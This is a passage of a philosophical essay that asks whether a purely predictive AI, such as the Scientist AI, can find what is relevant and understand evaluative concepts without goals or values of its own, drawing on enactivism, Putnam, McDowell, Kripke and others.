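Their standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It swims in fairly straight runs, broken up by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising and more often when it is falling, so its runs towards the sugar last longer. Over many runs it drifts towards the sugar, without a map or a list of facts to ignore. Kiverstein and colleagues conclude that an organism's needs already structure what it perceives, so it does not add relevance to neutral information.

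This account explains well why sugar matters to a bacterium, but is much weaker on how anything finds the relevant fact among trillions. The bacterium avoids R2D1's problem mainly because it responds to so few things, and natural selection settled which ones. A general intelligence also has to find what is relevant to questions that have no bearing on its survival, such as whether there are infinitely many primes. Kiverstein and colleagues point out that human concerns go far beyond survival to include many from social and cultural life. But a mathematician who cares deeply about a theorem still has to work out which lemma will help prove it.

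Some enactivists also have doubts. *Authors' Response* raises the concern that autonomy (this kind of self-maintenance) and sense-making are problematic foundations that may hinder good explanations of cognitive activity.

### Small worlds and large worlds

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious version of the argument. It distinguishes small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as chess, someone has specified all the possible situations and moves in advance. In a large world, cues are scarce and ambiguous, and most problems are badly defined. The paper holds that every algorithm exists in a small world, because its programmers have fixed the symbols it uses and the operations it can perform. Organisms, it argues, live in a large world and have to turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one before they can reason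 about it, a process it calls relevance realization.

What is relevant depends on the organism as well as its surroundings. Porpoises and single-celled paramecia both live in water. A paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices the stickiness but has to deal with the flow of water around its body.

Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why no algorithm could fully capture relevance realization. The features that might matter in a large world don't form a definite set, since one can always divide the world more finely or along different lines. Relevant features also don't share a property that could be used in a rule to identify them. The smell of gas matters to someone lighting a stove, and the colour of a wire matters to someone defusing a bomb, but the smell and the colour have nothing else in common.

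If a system has to search for what is relevant, it faces a regress. A search needs a defined space of options, and defining that space takes another search. Rules of thumb don't stop the regress, because each works only for certain kinds of problem. To match a new problem to one that a rule has solved before, the system must already have a way to pick out the relevant features of both.

On this account, organisms cope by balancing competing strategies. A bacterium that meets sugar and a toxin in the same place tends both to approach and to avoid it, and the balance between these tendencies shifts with circumstances. The organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it keep changing one another. Because evolution produces new goals and actions, nobody could have listed all the possibilities beforehand.

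Jaeger and colleagues extend the argument to Bayesian methods, which would include a system like LawZero's. A rule for updating probabilities doesn't determine which variables to include or which prior to start from. This objection has little force against Solomonoff induction, which covers every hypothesis, but it does apply to a machine that someone could build, such as the Scientist AI, because the probability formula doesn't determine where the generator should search.

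### Goals and who can have them

The argument combines the claim that relevance depends on goals with the claim that only living things can have goals of the right kind.

It is easy to accept that relevance depends on something like a goal. The colour of the walls is irrelevant to rescuing a battery but relevant to repainting the room. For a predictor, however, a question can take the place of a goal. A fact f is relevant to a statement y, in a context x, if learning f would change the probability of y:

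P(y | x, f) ≠ P(y | x).

Falling air pressure, unlike the forecaster's birthday, is relevant to whether it will rain tomorrow, regardless of what weather anyone wants. A predictor would still have to learn how to find the relevant facts quickly. Any finite intelligence must therefore judge which features matter to a given question or purpose, but it doesn't follow that the system must choose the question or prefer one answer to another.

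Jaeger and colleagues argue that only living things can have the kind of goals needed to make sense of the world. In their view, people give an algorithm its goals, whereas an organism has the goal of staying alive because of how it is organised. They say that motivation comes from fragility and mortality, and that a being for which nothing is good or bad can't tell what is relevant to it.

The argument depends largely on the words "for it". If nothing is good or bad for a system, then nothing matters to it. But a test of general intelligence measures whether the system can find what is relevant to a problem, which may be someone else's. An accountant looks for the clause that affects a client's tax bill, even if it doesn't affect the accountant. The accountant is alive and has goals, so the example doesn't prove that a machine could do the same work, but it does show that finding what is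 relevant is different from finding what is relevant to oneself.

Dennett's story also gives a reason to doubt that a stake would solve the problem, since a stake can motivate a search for the relevant facts without revealing what they are. R1 failed even though its only task was to fend for itself and the battery was its own energy supply. An enactivist can answer that R1 did not produce and maintain itself as a cell does, so its designers had merely assigned it the task. But living things also miss relevant facts. One of Dennett's examples of stupidity is a person who lights a match to look into a fuel tank. That person's life is at stake, and the relevant fact still doesn't come to mind.

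Enactivists disagree about whether the goals must belong to something alive. Kiverstein and colleagues discuss robots with "sensorimotor autonomy", meaning patterns of movement and perception that sustain one another much as the processes in a cell do. These patterns could give a robot norms of its own even if it had no metabolism. If this worked, it would refute the claim that only organisms can have intrinsic goals. It would not help defenders of the pure predictor, though, because the robot would still have the kind of stake they want to leave out.

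### From "not fully formalizable" to "not achievable by a machine"

Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization, but argue that it will never capture the process completely. They call this an incompleteness argument. Its conclusion is fairly modest, yet the paper ends by calling purely algorithmic systems that think and act like humans a "pipe dream". That stronger claim needs further premises, which the paper doesn't establish.

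The lack of a formal theory of relevance doesn't rule out a program that finds relevant things. Nobody can write down a rule for recognising their aunt's face, but neural networks recognise faces using completely formal arithmetic that contains no statement of such a rule.

The regress is also a problem only for a system that has to calculate which frame to use before it uses one. Organisms avoid this because evolution has already shaped what they respond to. Jaeger and colleagues describe the bacterium's responses as habits formed by trial and error over countless generations. Training could stop the regress in a machine similarly, by adjusting a network until it responds to the features that reduce its errors. They could reply that engineers fix the network's inputs and its loss, while evolution can produce new senses and new goals. This difference is real, but an individual person also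 has to work with the senses that evolution supplied, so a machine doesn't need to grow new ones to match a well-educated adult.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. But another system can prove any one of those truths by adding it as an axiom, and Gödel did not show that people can prove all the truths a system misses. Similarly, what algorithms leave out would put them below humans only if humans left out less. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that no limited being can precisely define everything in the world.

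The distinction between mimicking a process and carrying it out matters for some processes and not for others. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a simulated addition gives the right sum. Staying alive is like the storm, because modelling a cell's metabolism doesn't nourish the program. Picking out the facts that bear on a question looks more like addition. If a system that mimics this picks the right facts every time, even in unfamiliar cases, it is hard to say what it has failed to do.

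One could still defend the stronger conclusion by pointing to tasks that machines can't perform. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger lists seven marks of general intelligence and says that only reasoning, problem solving and some learning can be properly formalized. The others are common-sense knowledge, coping with ambiguity, creating new representations, and setting and adjusting one's own goals. Requiring a system to set its own goals rules out a pure predictor by definition, as Roli and colleagues also did, but the other six can be tested.

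Test results have counted against this view. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), who themselves work in the enactive tradition, report that language models have made the Winograd schema challenge obsolete. This test asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences where only common sense can settle it. Models have also passed harder successors that researchers designed to defeat them. Barandiaran and Almendros say these models ended a long "cease-fire" in which people conceded rule-bound tasks to machines and kept everything that needed common sense.

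### Caring about getting the world right

The philosophers John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith also think that intelligence requires a stake, but they connect it with truth more than with metabolism. In Haugeland's phrase, a thinker must "give a damn". Smith develops the idea in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, which distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Smith thinks that machines are very good at reckoning, which is the manipulation of representations. Neural networks keep details that older systems threw away, and sometimes learn for themselves how to divide the world into objects and properties. Judgement is the ability to hold those representations accountable to the world. Smith thinks that it requires a system to be vulnerable to real threats and willing to "go to bat" for the truth.

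Smith gives the example of a cup of coffee that seems to leap two inches into the air. Smith would not believe it, because cups don't leap by themselves, and would take the apparent leap as evidence of a mistake. Someone must have jostled the desk, or perhaps Smith blinked.

A predictor could reach the same verdict from its probabilities. It would not need to care about appearance or reality to tell them apart. If it gives a spontaneous leap a prior probability of 10^−15 and a jostled desk a prior of 10^−3, and either would produce the same appearance, then the jostled desk is still 10^12 times as probable as the leap after the observation.

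Smith's better point is about cases where no available description fits. A person with judgement can then question the whole scheme of description, and Smith holds that no finite model of the world contains everything that might turn out to be relevant. A predictor that only averages over its existing theories can't question its scheme in this way. In the Scientist AI, the generator would have to propose the new scheme, and it is an open question how good such a generator could be. Caring might help here, because someone who cares keeps looking for a better scheme when others would settle for the existing theories.

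But the kind of caring that would help is caring about getting the right answer, which is different from being vulnerable. Courts exclude jurors who stand to gain or lose from a verdict, because a personal stake tends to distort judgement, yet they still want jurors who care about reaching the correct verdict. Smith's examples support the need for a commitment to epistemic standards, and the pure predictor already conforms to some of those. Smith would say that conforming to a standard is less than being committed to it. That may be right, but the coffee cup example doesn't show that the difference affects which conclusions a system reaches.

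Smith also points out that people leave adults in charge of children because no list of instructions covers everything that matters. A child left in charge might let a catastrophe happen and protest, "But I did everything you said!" Hasselberger and Lott (2023) make a similar but fuller argument in *Where lies the grail*. They require a machine to show the same practical intelligence as a person, but not to work the way a brain does. They argue that common sense is tied to practical wisdom, meaning good judgement about how to act and live well, because real situations come with no fixed list of aims or relevant features.

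If Hasselberger and Lott are right, looking after a child well takes moral and other evaluative commitments as well as knowledge of facts. Their argument is strong when applied to babysitting, but it applies less directly to a system that only answers questions, which might estimate what a wise babysitter would do without being one. They could object that nobody can make that estimate reliably in new situations without sharing the babysitter's outlook. Whether that is true depends on how well someone can understand evaluative ideas without accepting them.

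### Froese's dilemma

Language models have caused a dispute among enactivists. Tom Froese, who co-wrote *The Problem of Meaning*, argues in *Sense-Making Reconsidered* that these models have a linguistic competence that enactivists long considered impossible without a living being's perspective. So either language models are sense-makers despite having no biological bodies, or this kind of competence does not require sense-making.

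Froese is responding to Adam Frank, Evan Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser, who wrote in 2024 that no AI system comes close to realizing relevance. Froese thinks their position gets much of its force from the failures of earlier AI, and that language models have now overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge in practice. Froese also thinks separating competence from sense-making would create a problem for enactivists. They hold that human cognition is bound up with lived experience, and a machine that could do the same things without experience would cast doubt on this. Froese therefore accepts that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological body.

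This is a considerable change of view from *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, in which Christoph Durt, Froese and Thomas Fuchs explained the models' abilities by the patterns that people leave in the language they use, and did not credit the models with understanding.

Anyone who calls a language model a sense-maker has to say what is good or bad for it, which is difficult. Barandiaran and Almendros find that a language model fails two conditions for autonomous agency, because it is not the product of its own activity and doesn't generate its own norms. It partly fails a third, because it is not fully the source of its interaction with the world. Froese can answer that these conditions come from studying organisms, and that enactivists now have to work out which of them apply to all sense-makers and which only to organic ones. That is a reasonable research programme,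 but enactivists used self-maintenance and precariousness to explain how anything could be good or bad for a system. If they drop those conditions, they need another explanation, or "sense-making" will mean little more than handling language well.

Enactivists could instead say that linguistic competence doesn't need sense-making. This concedes less than Froese suggests, because two systems can arrive at the same ability by different routes. Flapping is essential to how birds fly, even though aeroplanes fly without it. Similarly, human thought could depend entirely on lived experience even if a machine used language without it. Enactivists would keep their theory of human and animal minds but give up the claim that nothing else could make sense of the world.

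Barandiaran and Almendros take roughly this view. They call a language model a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks with a built-in purpose without having purposes of its own. Of the two options, this one fits the evidence better. It also gives defenders of the pure predictor most of what they need, provided the competence doesn't depend on somebody else's sense-making.

### Relevance borrowed from human text

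Making sense of the world may well depend on having something at stake. Language models learn from text by people who had needs and interests, and who wrote about what mattered to them. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the models pick up human values along with human knowledge, and that this lets them focus on what is relevant.

Heylighen agrees with the enactivists about where values come from. Living things have to maintain themselves, and evolution has given them internal stand-ins for natural selection. For instance, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. A language model has nothing of this kind. If the power failed, it would stop without trying to restore the supply. Heylighen says it has "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values".

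According to Heylighen, the acquired preferences let the model avoid the relevance problem. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10,000^500, or 10^2000, different forms, far too many to evaluate. A language model goes straight to the continuations that are plausible given what people have written. After the words "Killing innocent people is", it will very probably continue with something like "morally wrong".

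A model that writes a 500-word text one word at a time, from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, calculates about five million probabilities, far fewer than if it scored every possible 500-word text. This saving comes from working step by step and has nothing to do with values, so the arithmetic proves less than it seems to. But the model learns good probabilities for each step from human text, and to do that it has to represent what writers treat as relevant.

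Heylighen concludes that in language models, as in living things, knowledge and values are not separate. This goes too far. A model that predicts "morally wrong" after an ordinary opening may predict something quite different in a murderer's speech in a novel, and both predictions can be accurate. The example shows that the model represents human values, but not that those values guide it. (Many chatbots have also had training by reward, which can give them preferences that prediction alone would not.)

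People also supply relevance when they use a model. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls this "agency-loaning". The user brings an aim, and the model amplifies it without having a will of its own.

An enactivist can argue that machines make sense of the world only because living beings did so first. This is historically correct, and it would also apply to the Scientist AI, since contextualization keeps a record of what people wrote. But someone who learns an ability from others can still have it as their own. Medical students learn from their teachers which symptoms matter, and later use that knowledge on patients their teachers never saw. The question is whether a model can likewise extend its sense of relevance to problems where no human writer has already identified what matters, since a merely borrowed sense of relevance should fail on them.

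### Relevance realization in software

Some engineers have used the theory of relevance realization as a design guide. In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) built R3CON, a system for answering questions about collections of documents too large for a language model to read at once. They took from the theory the ideas that relevance depends on the task and that it changes as one learns more.

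R3CON first has a language model summarise what each document contributes to the question. The model then summarises each document again, this time with the summaries of all the other documents but not the document's own earlier summary, so that a mistake in the first summary doesn't carry over. Next, the model designs a structure for the information, such as a table or a graph, and fills it in from the original documents. A program that can write and run code then works out the answer.

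Theologitis and colleagues illustrate this by asking how many people Dracula killed on the voyage to England and during his stay there in Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. In one cutting, an unidentified corpse is found tied to the helm of a ship. This alone adds no name to the list of victims. But the captain ends his log by writing that he plans to tie his hands to the wheel, so the corpse must be the captain, the last of the nine people aboard. In R3CON's first round, the summary of the cutting mentions a dead helmsman, who is then identified as the captain in the second round. R3CON found all 13 victims, while the nine systems it was compared with all missed the deaths on the ship.

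R3CON beat the best of those systems by about 20 and 8 percentage points on two sets of test questions about large document collections. Using a small, cheap model, it also did better than Anthropic's Claude Code running a much stronger model, at less than a third of the cost.

These results count against the view that only a living body can revise its judgement of what is relevant. R3CON changes its assessment of a document in light of the others, and it has no stake in the answer. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that a fixed set of documents and a clear question already make a small world, so the hardest part was done before the program started. That is a fair description of the experiment, but it also implies that much of the work of lawyers, doctors and historians takes place in small worlds. R3CON's users still have to choose the question, and nothing in its design would lead it to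 look into Dracula's victims unless somebody asked.

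## The case that meanings and descriptions already contain evaluations

A good babysitter can tell that a joke is cruel before anyone cries. Whether a predictor could do the same without sharing the babysitter's outlook depends on what kind of concept "cruel" is. Philosophers call it a thick concept, meaning that it appears to both describe and evaluate. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate something but convey little about what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "selfish" as an example of a thick concept. Calling an act selfish normally criticises it, but not every bad act is selfish, because a selfish person must also put herself ahead of others.

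Words like these are common in history, law, medicine and gossip. If nobody could learn to use them from a neutral standpoint, a system without values would fail to understand much of what people say.

### Putnam on facts and values

Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues against the idea that factual description is always free of evaluation. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers who modelled all knowledge on science, held a strict version of this idea. One of their leaders, Rudolf Carnap, came to recognise only two kinds of descriptive word. An observation term, such as "blue" or "hot", names something that a very simple test can detect. A theoretical term, such as "electron", counts as descriptive if it helps a theory predict observations.

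Putnam imagines a historian who calls a Roman emperor cruel and means it as a description. The word helps readers understand how the emperor felt and acted, and how other people saw him. But no simple test detects cruelty, and the historian isn't postulating a hidden quantity like electric charge, so Carnap would have had to dismiss the description as nonsense. Putnam thinks the example shows that the positivists' idea of a fact was too narrow.

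A defender of the pure predictor could agree with Putnam and treat cruelty as a pattern worth learning because it improves forecasts. Putnam mentions, for example, that a regime's cruelties may provoke rebellions. But the predictor can use this pattern only if it can identify which acts are cruel, and Putnam thinks that takes some grasp of an evaluative point of view.

Putnam also argues that science depends on values. Scientists prefer theories that are coherent, plausible, simple or even beautiful, and each of these preferences is a judgement about how one ought to reason. From the early 1950s Carnap tried and failed to replace such judgements with an algorithm for choosing hypotheses. Solomonoff's formula comes close to what Carnap wanted, but it gives more weight to short programs, and that weighting is itself an epistemic value.

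No one can check whether these values lead to the truth without relying on them. Suppose a historian finds that the simpler theory turned out to be true in 80 of 100 old scientific disputes. The historian still has to use coherence and simplicity to decide which theories were true, which records to trust and whether the next dispute will resemble those 100. Putnam accepts that this reasoning is circular but thinks it is justification enough.

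This part of the argument succeeds, but it shows only that a predictor needs epistemic standards, which defenders of purely predictive intelligence already grant. Putnam says that epistemic and ethical values reflect different concerns. *The Last Collapse?* (2022), a review of Putnam's book, explains that he objects to inflating the distinction between description and evaluation into a dichotomy, not to the distinction itself. A scientist's preference for simple theories therefore gives no reason to think that a predictor must care about suffering. Thick concepts would give such a reason if a system had to care in order to learn them.

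### Predicting what people will call cruel

The easiest way to keep facts and values apart is to split each thick concept into a description and an evaluation. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare suggested something like this for "cruel", with "causes deep suffering" as the description and "wrong" as the evaluation. Putnam objects that this description doesn't match the acts we call cruel. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who sets out to corrupt a gifted young person to stop their talent from developing may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. The description isn't neutral either, because "suffering" and "deep" aren't neutral words.

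John McDowell turned this kind of difficulty into a general argument in 1981. He imagined a close-knit community with its own idea of some virtue, and an outsider who wants to predict which actions its members will praise. If the concept consists of a neutral description plus an attitude, the outsider could learn the description, ignore the attitude and still predict every new case. McDowell thinks this is impossible, and concludes that the concept can't be divided into those two parts. Williams agreed that an observer has to grasp a concept's "evaluative point" to know what falls under it, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the book that gave thick concepts their name.

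McDowell and Williams make a claim about what a predictor would lack. In a passage that Elstein and Hurka (2009) quote in full in *From Thick to Thin*, McDowell says that predicting the community's judgements need not be difficult for someone who doesn't share its admiration, but is difficult for someone who doesn't even try to make sense of that admiration. Modelling what the members hope for and fear, and how these concerns lead them to admire some actions, would be an attempt to make sense of it. McDowell's argument therefore counts against a system that ignores values, but not against one that represents them without holding them.

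Putnam's requirement is stricter, because he thinks that someone who had never shared the relevant ethical point of view could not have acquired a concept such as cruelty. Someone who already has the concept need only identify with that point of view in imagination to use it. If he is right, a pure predictor could never understand cruelty, because it has never shared any point of view.

But people do seem to learn thick concepts without sharing the values they express. A lifelong atheist can become a good judge of what believers will find blasphemous. Putnam could reply that the atheist knows from other convictions how it feels to see something precious insulted. That is a fair reply, and human examples can't refute it, since everyone values something. It is, however, a conjecture about how people learn, and it would be false if a system without values could predict such judgements well in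 unfamiliar cases.

Thick judgements must also fit the facts, which makes them easier to learn than pure expressions of approval. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* gives the example of infidelity. An accusation of infidelity is partly an evaluation, but the accuser must withdraw it if the accused broke no agreement. A predictor can use this link to forecast an accusation from a broken agreement or infer a broken agreement from an accusation.

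### Evaluations that can be taken apart

Some philosophers, known as separabilists, still think that thick concepts consist of distinct descriptive and evaluative parts. Elstein and Hurka concede that nobody can tell what a virtue term applies to without making or knowing some evaluations. But they reply that McDowell refuted only the crudest analysis, in which the description alone determines what the word applies to. That analysis fits an insult like "Kraut", which means a German and adds contempt. For other words, the description may only limit what the word could apply to, and evaluation determines the rest.

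Their main example is "distributively just". On their analysis, a distribution is just if it is good because of certain properties it has as a distribution, and the word's meaning doesn't specify which properties. If one person thinks equal shares are just and another thinks shares should match merit, the two are using the same concept but disagree about which properties make a distribution good. Both would be misusing the concept if they applied it to an act of helping a stranger.

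The description of courage also contains an evaluation. Roughly, a courageous act is good because the agent risks harm for something worth more than that harm. Someone who runs into a burning house to save a child is courageous, but someone who does it to save a hat is rash. An observer who didn't know what people consider worth a risk would often confuse the two.

Elstein and Hurka distinguish knowing what a community means to call just from knowing what is actually just. The first requires knowing which properties its members believe make a distribution good, and the second requires knowing which properties do make it good. A predictor can learn the members' beliefs by observing that they praise equal shares and complain about unequal ones, but no psychological evidence can establish whether those beliefs are right.

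Hare also replied that some thick words don't commit the speaker to any evaluation. He cited a classroom incident in which one boy spat in another's face and the victim hit him. The teacher said the spitting was rude. Afterwards the victim told the other boy, with a grin, "I will grant you that, it was rude." Hare took this as a case of accepting the description without condemning the act.

Putnam answers that a value can be real and still be outweighed. The remark that rudeness is sometimes right is worth making because rudeness normally counts against an act, whereas nobody would bother to remark that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

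Simon Blackburn, another separabilist, adds that people need to separate description from evaluation in order to criticise an evaluation. In his example, people who call grown women "cute" are admiring an infantile, unthreatening appearance, and a critic has to be able to identify that appearance without admiring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that opponents of separabilism can make the same criticism by accepting that the word has to do with such an appearance and denying that any such appearance deserves admiration.

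Factors that aren't specific to evaluation may also explain why no neutral description seems to capture exactly what an evaluative word covers, as Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context*. "Tall", for instance, doesn't correspond to any fixed range of heights, since a tall child can be shorter than a short basketball player, but nobody concludes from this that using the word requires admiring height.

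The dispute over whether a thick word's descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated is mostly about how meanings are built, and a predictor's defenders don't need to win it. Either way, the predictor has to represent evaluations in detail to predict how people will use thick words. Neither side shows that the predictor must have moral or other evaluative commitments of its own.

Thick words create a problem for a predictor that answers in ordinary language. People who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but they are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask whether she is. Using the word seems to convey approval of that morality, even in a denial or a question. A predictor that answered "0.9" to "Is Isolde chaste?" might therefore seem to endorse a standard that it didn't use in its estimate.

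### Meaning and what one ought to say

Even if "cruel" is an unusual word, a broader argument holds that every word involves an evaluation, because to mean anything is to be subject to rules about what one ought to say. McDowell's argument about virtue terms already drew on this idea. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, traces it to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, says it is natural to think of meaning as a contract, in which learning a word "obliges us subsequently" to judge and speak in certain ways.

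Saul Kripke gave the best-known version in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out 68 + 57. The answer should be 125, but a sceptic suggests that this person always meant "quus" by "plus", where x quus y is the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and is 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done so far fits both rules.

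Kripke argues that a person's disposition to say 125 doesn't determine that they should say it, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. In his view, the relation between meaning and future use is normative. Wittgenstein, as Kripke reads him, concludes that no fact about an individual determines what they mean, and that we say people mean "plus" when their answers agree with the community's.

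A predictor that prefers simple rules would expect 125, just as it would use the simplest rule to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Kripke would say that simplicity helps us choose between two hypotheses only if there is already a fact they are about, and he is right that appealing to simplicity doesn't answer the sceptic. But the sceptic's doubt applies equally to people, so it can't show that people understand addition and predictors don't.

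Critics deny that meaning creates obligations. In *Is Meaning Normative?* (2006), Anandi Hattiangadi distinguishes meeting a standard from being obliged to meet it. If "horse" means horse, the word applies correctly to horses and incorrectly to cows. This correctness condition gives nobody a reason to act. A child may fall below the height limit for a fairground ride without doing anything wrong. Similarly, a farmer who calls a cow a horse to trick a buyer has said something false, and perhaps ought not to have lied, but the objection to lying comes from morality, not from the meaning of "horse".

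Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss add a regress argument in *Against Content Normativity* (2009). If thoughts got their content from rules that the thinker follows, the thinker would need some attitude towards those rules. That attitude would also have content, which would require further rules.

The critics can still explain why it sounds natural to say that one ought to answer 125. Papineau (1999), in *Normativity and Judgement*, reports John Broome's observation that "you ought to do X" is often short for "if you want Y, and X is a means to it, you ought to do X". On this reading, a person ought to answer 125 if they want to give the right sum. A predictor may not want to give the right sum, but 125 is still the right sum, and training can penalise any other answer.

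The critics have the stronger argument. Correctness conditions are enough for truth and falsehood, and a system can conform to them without any sense of obligation. Even if Kripke were right, the "ought" would be a standard for using words, which is closest to an epistemic standard and very different from a preference about what happens in the world.

### Interpretation, inference and biological function

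Donald Davidson asked how anyone could begin to understand an unknown language. An interpreter needs to know what a speaker believes to work out what the speaker's sentence means, but the sentence is the main evidence for the belief. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is for the interpreter to assume that speakers are mostly right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards.

In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in where the rear mast stands. Either the companion has misjudged the boat or he uses "yawl" for ketches. If the chance of misjudging a boat in plain view is 2 per cent and the chance that he uses the word differently is 10 per cent, the second explanation is about five times as likely. A predictor could make this calculation, but only because it already has a good deal of information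 about speakers and boats. With a wholly unknown language, it would have to start by assuming some link between what people say and what is true.

The Scientist AI includes an assumption of this kind, since it must consider a claim's truth as one possible reason somebody made it. Charity about beliefs therefore requires epistemic standards. Davidson later extended charity to values, arguing that nobody could interpret a creature whose desires made no sense by the interpreter's own standards. This comes closer to requiring the interpreter to value something. However, a predictor could start from a detailed model of typical human desires, just as a doctor who feels no pain could still learn what usually hurts.

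Robert Brandom's inferentialism, set out in *Making It Explicit* (1994), explains meaning by the role claims play in reasoning. A parrot can learn to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, but according to Brandom it doesn't understand the word, because it doesn't grasp that red things are coloured or that a thing that is red all over isn't green. Someone who makes a claim is committed to what follows from it and must justify it if challenged. Speakers keep track of what they and others are committed and entitled to, much as players keep score in a game.

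A good predictor can do much more than the parrot. It would give a probability near 1 to "coloured" given "red", and near 0 to "green all over". It could also track which commitments each person in an argument has taken on. Brandom would object that it makes no commitments itself, since it takes responsibility for nothing. If such responsibility is essential to meaning, then a pure predictor doesn't strictly assert anything. But the missing commitment is to defend and correct one's claims, which is part of good reasoning and doesn't involve wanting any particular outcome. People can still rely on a pure predictor, as they rely on weather forecasts from programs that take no responsibility for them.

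In Ruth Millikan's theory, a form of teleosemantics, meaning comes from biological function. A honeybee's dance indicates where nectar is because past dances helped the hive when they matched the nectar's location, which is why bees still dance. A dance that sends bees to an empty field is mistaken even if no bee notices. Similarly, a heart is supposed to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals with hearts survived, and this is true even if nobody evaluates the heart.

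On this theory, the pure predictor could have meaningful internal states. Training keeps the settings that lower the loss, so a state inside the network may acquire the function of indicating rain in much the same way. But it's unclear whether the states of a network trained on text have the function of tracking rain or only the word "rain". Contextualization, which separates facts from what people said, would help to support the first answer. In either case, the function comes from a history of selection, so the system's states can have meaning without any of the five kinds of value judgement.

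### Learning meaning from patterns of use

Linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed in the 1950s that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words that appear around it. One simple measure compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose "cruel" makes up one word in 10,000 and "tyrant" one in 100,000. By chance, "cruel tyrant" would make up one pair of neighbouring words in a billion. If it actually makes up one in ten million, the pair is 100 times as common as expected by chance, an association of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Words with similar associations, such as "cruel" and "brutal", tend to have similar meanings. Language models learn far richer patterns from the same kind of evidence.

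If patterns of use are enough for meaning, then evaluations are part of those patterns. A model learns that writers who call a teacher cruel rarely praise him without qualification. It learns this in the same way it learns that "tyrant" can follow "cruel", and it doesn't need to disapprove of anyone to do so.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, object that this approach treats a language as a finished thing that a dataset could contain. They regard language as something people do together, with bodies and with something at risk. One of their examples is "algospeak", the altered wording people use on heavily controlled online platforms. Users who expect software to remove posts about killing may write "unalive" instead of "kill", then switch to another word once the software starts detecting that one.

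The example shows that meanings change for reasons outside the text, so a model with a fixed dataset will fall behind. But a person who has been away for a year will too, and both can catch up by reading new posts. Birhane and McGann's main conclusion is that language models aren't linguistic agents in the way humans are. Defenders of a pure predictor can accept this, because it isn't supposed to be an agent of any kind.

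### Asking a predictor about harm

The difference between predicting an evaluation and making one matters in practice when someone asks a predictor whether an action will cause harm. "Harm" is also a thick concept, since a harmful act must leave someone worse off, and judging someone worse off is an evaluation.

Bengio and colleagues try to keep moral disputes out of the Scientist AI's facts. The data records "torture is wrong" as something a certain person said. Everyone can agree that the person said it, whatever their moral views. They concede that the system is not guaranteed to reach the moral truth, if there is one, and limit their claims about accuracy to statements that are definitely true or false. They intend the system to treat questions about future harm as purely factual hypotheses.

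This works well in ordinary cases. Suppose a factory manager asks whether pouring a solvent into a river will cause harm, and the predictor gives a 90 per cent chance that at least ten people downstream will fall ill. Almost everyone counts illness as harm, so the manager needs no further answer. Predicting what residents would call harmful could be less useful, because those who had never heard of the solvent might call it harmless. The predictor would have to predict what they would say if they knew the facts.

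Suppose a new drug ends grief within a week of a death. Patients who take it sleep well, return to work and remember the dead person accurately, and it has no side effects. People who agree about every medical fact could still disagree about whether the drug harms patients. Some say it relieves useless pain, while others say it does harm because grief is part of having loved someone.

Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that 70 per cent of doctors and 20 per cent of bereaved people would call the drug harmful. A rule that blocks whatever a majority would call harmful blocks the drug if only doctors count, but allows it if both groups count equally, because the figure is then 45 per cent. Someone has to decide whose opinions count and by how much, because the forecast doesn't determine this.

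The 45 per cent figure is a forecast of what people would say, not the probability that the drug is harmful, and it could be accurate even if the majority were wrong. In 1949 António Egas Moniz won a Nobel Prize for work on lobotomy, an operation that left many patients calm but apathetic. If a predictor had been asked that year what leading doctors would say about the operation, it might well have predicted "beneficial". Asking what people would say after much longer reflection is an improvement, but someone still has to choose which people and what kind of reflection.

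One could instead ask the Scientist AI directly whether the drug is harmful and leave public opinion out of the question. But moral statements then face the same test as the posts about a flat Earth. If C is the claim that torture is wrong and S is the record of everyone who has condemned torture, the record raises the probability of C only if

P(S | C) > P(S | not C).

Scientists may come to agree about stars because of what the stars are like. Williams saw no hope of showing that people who reflect on ethics would come to agree because their conclusions were true. If he was right, the condemnations are equally likely whether C is true or false, so even a million of them leave the probability of C at its prior value. Some moral philosophers think that moral truths help explain moral beliefs, and they would expect the condemnations to count as evidence. This dispute is about ethics itself,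 so more data or computing power wouldn't settle it.

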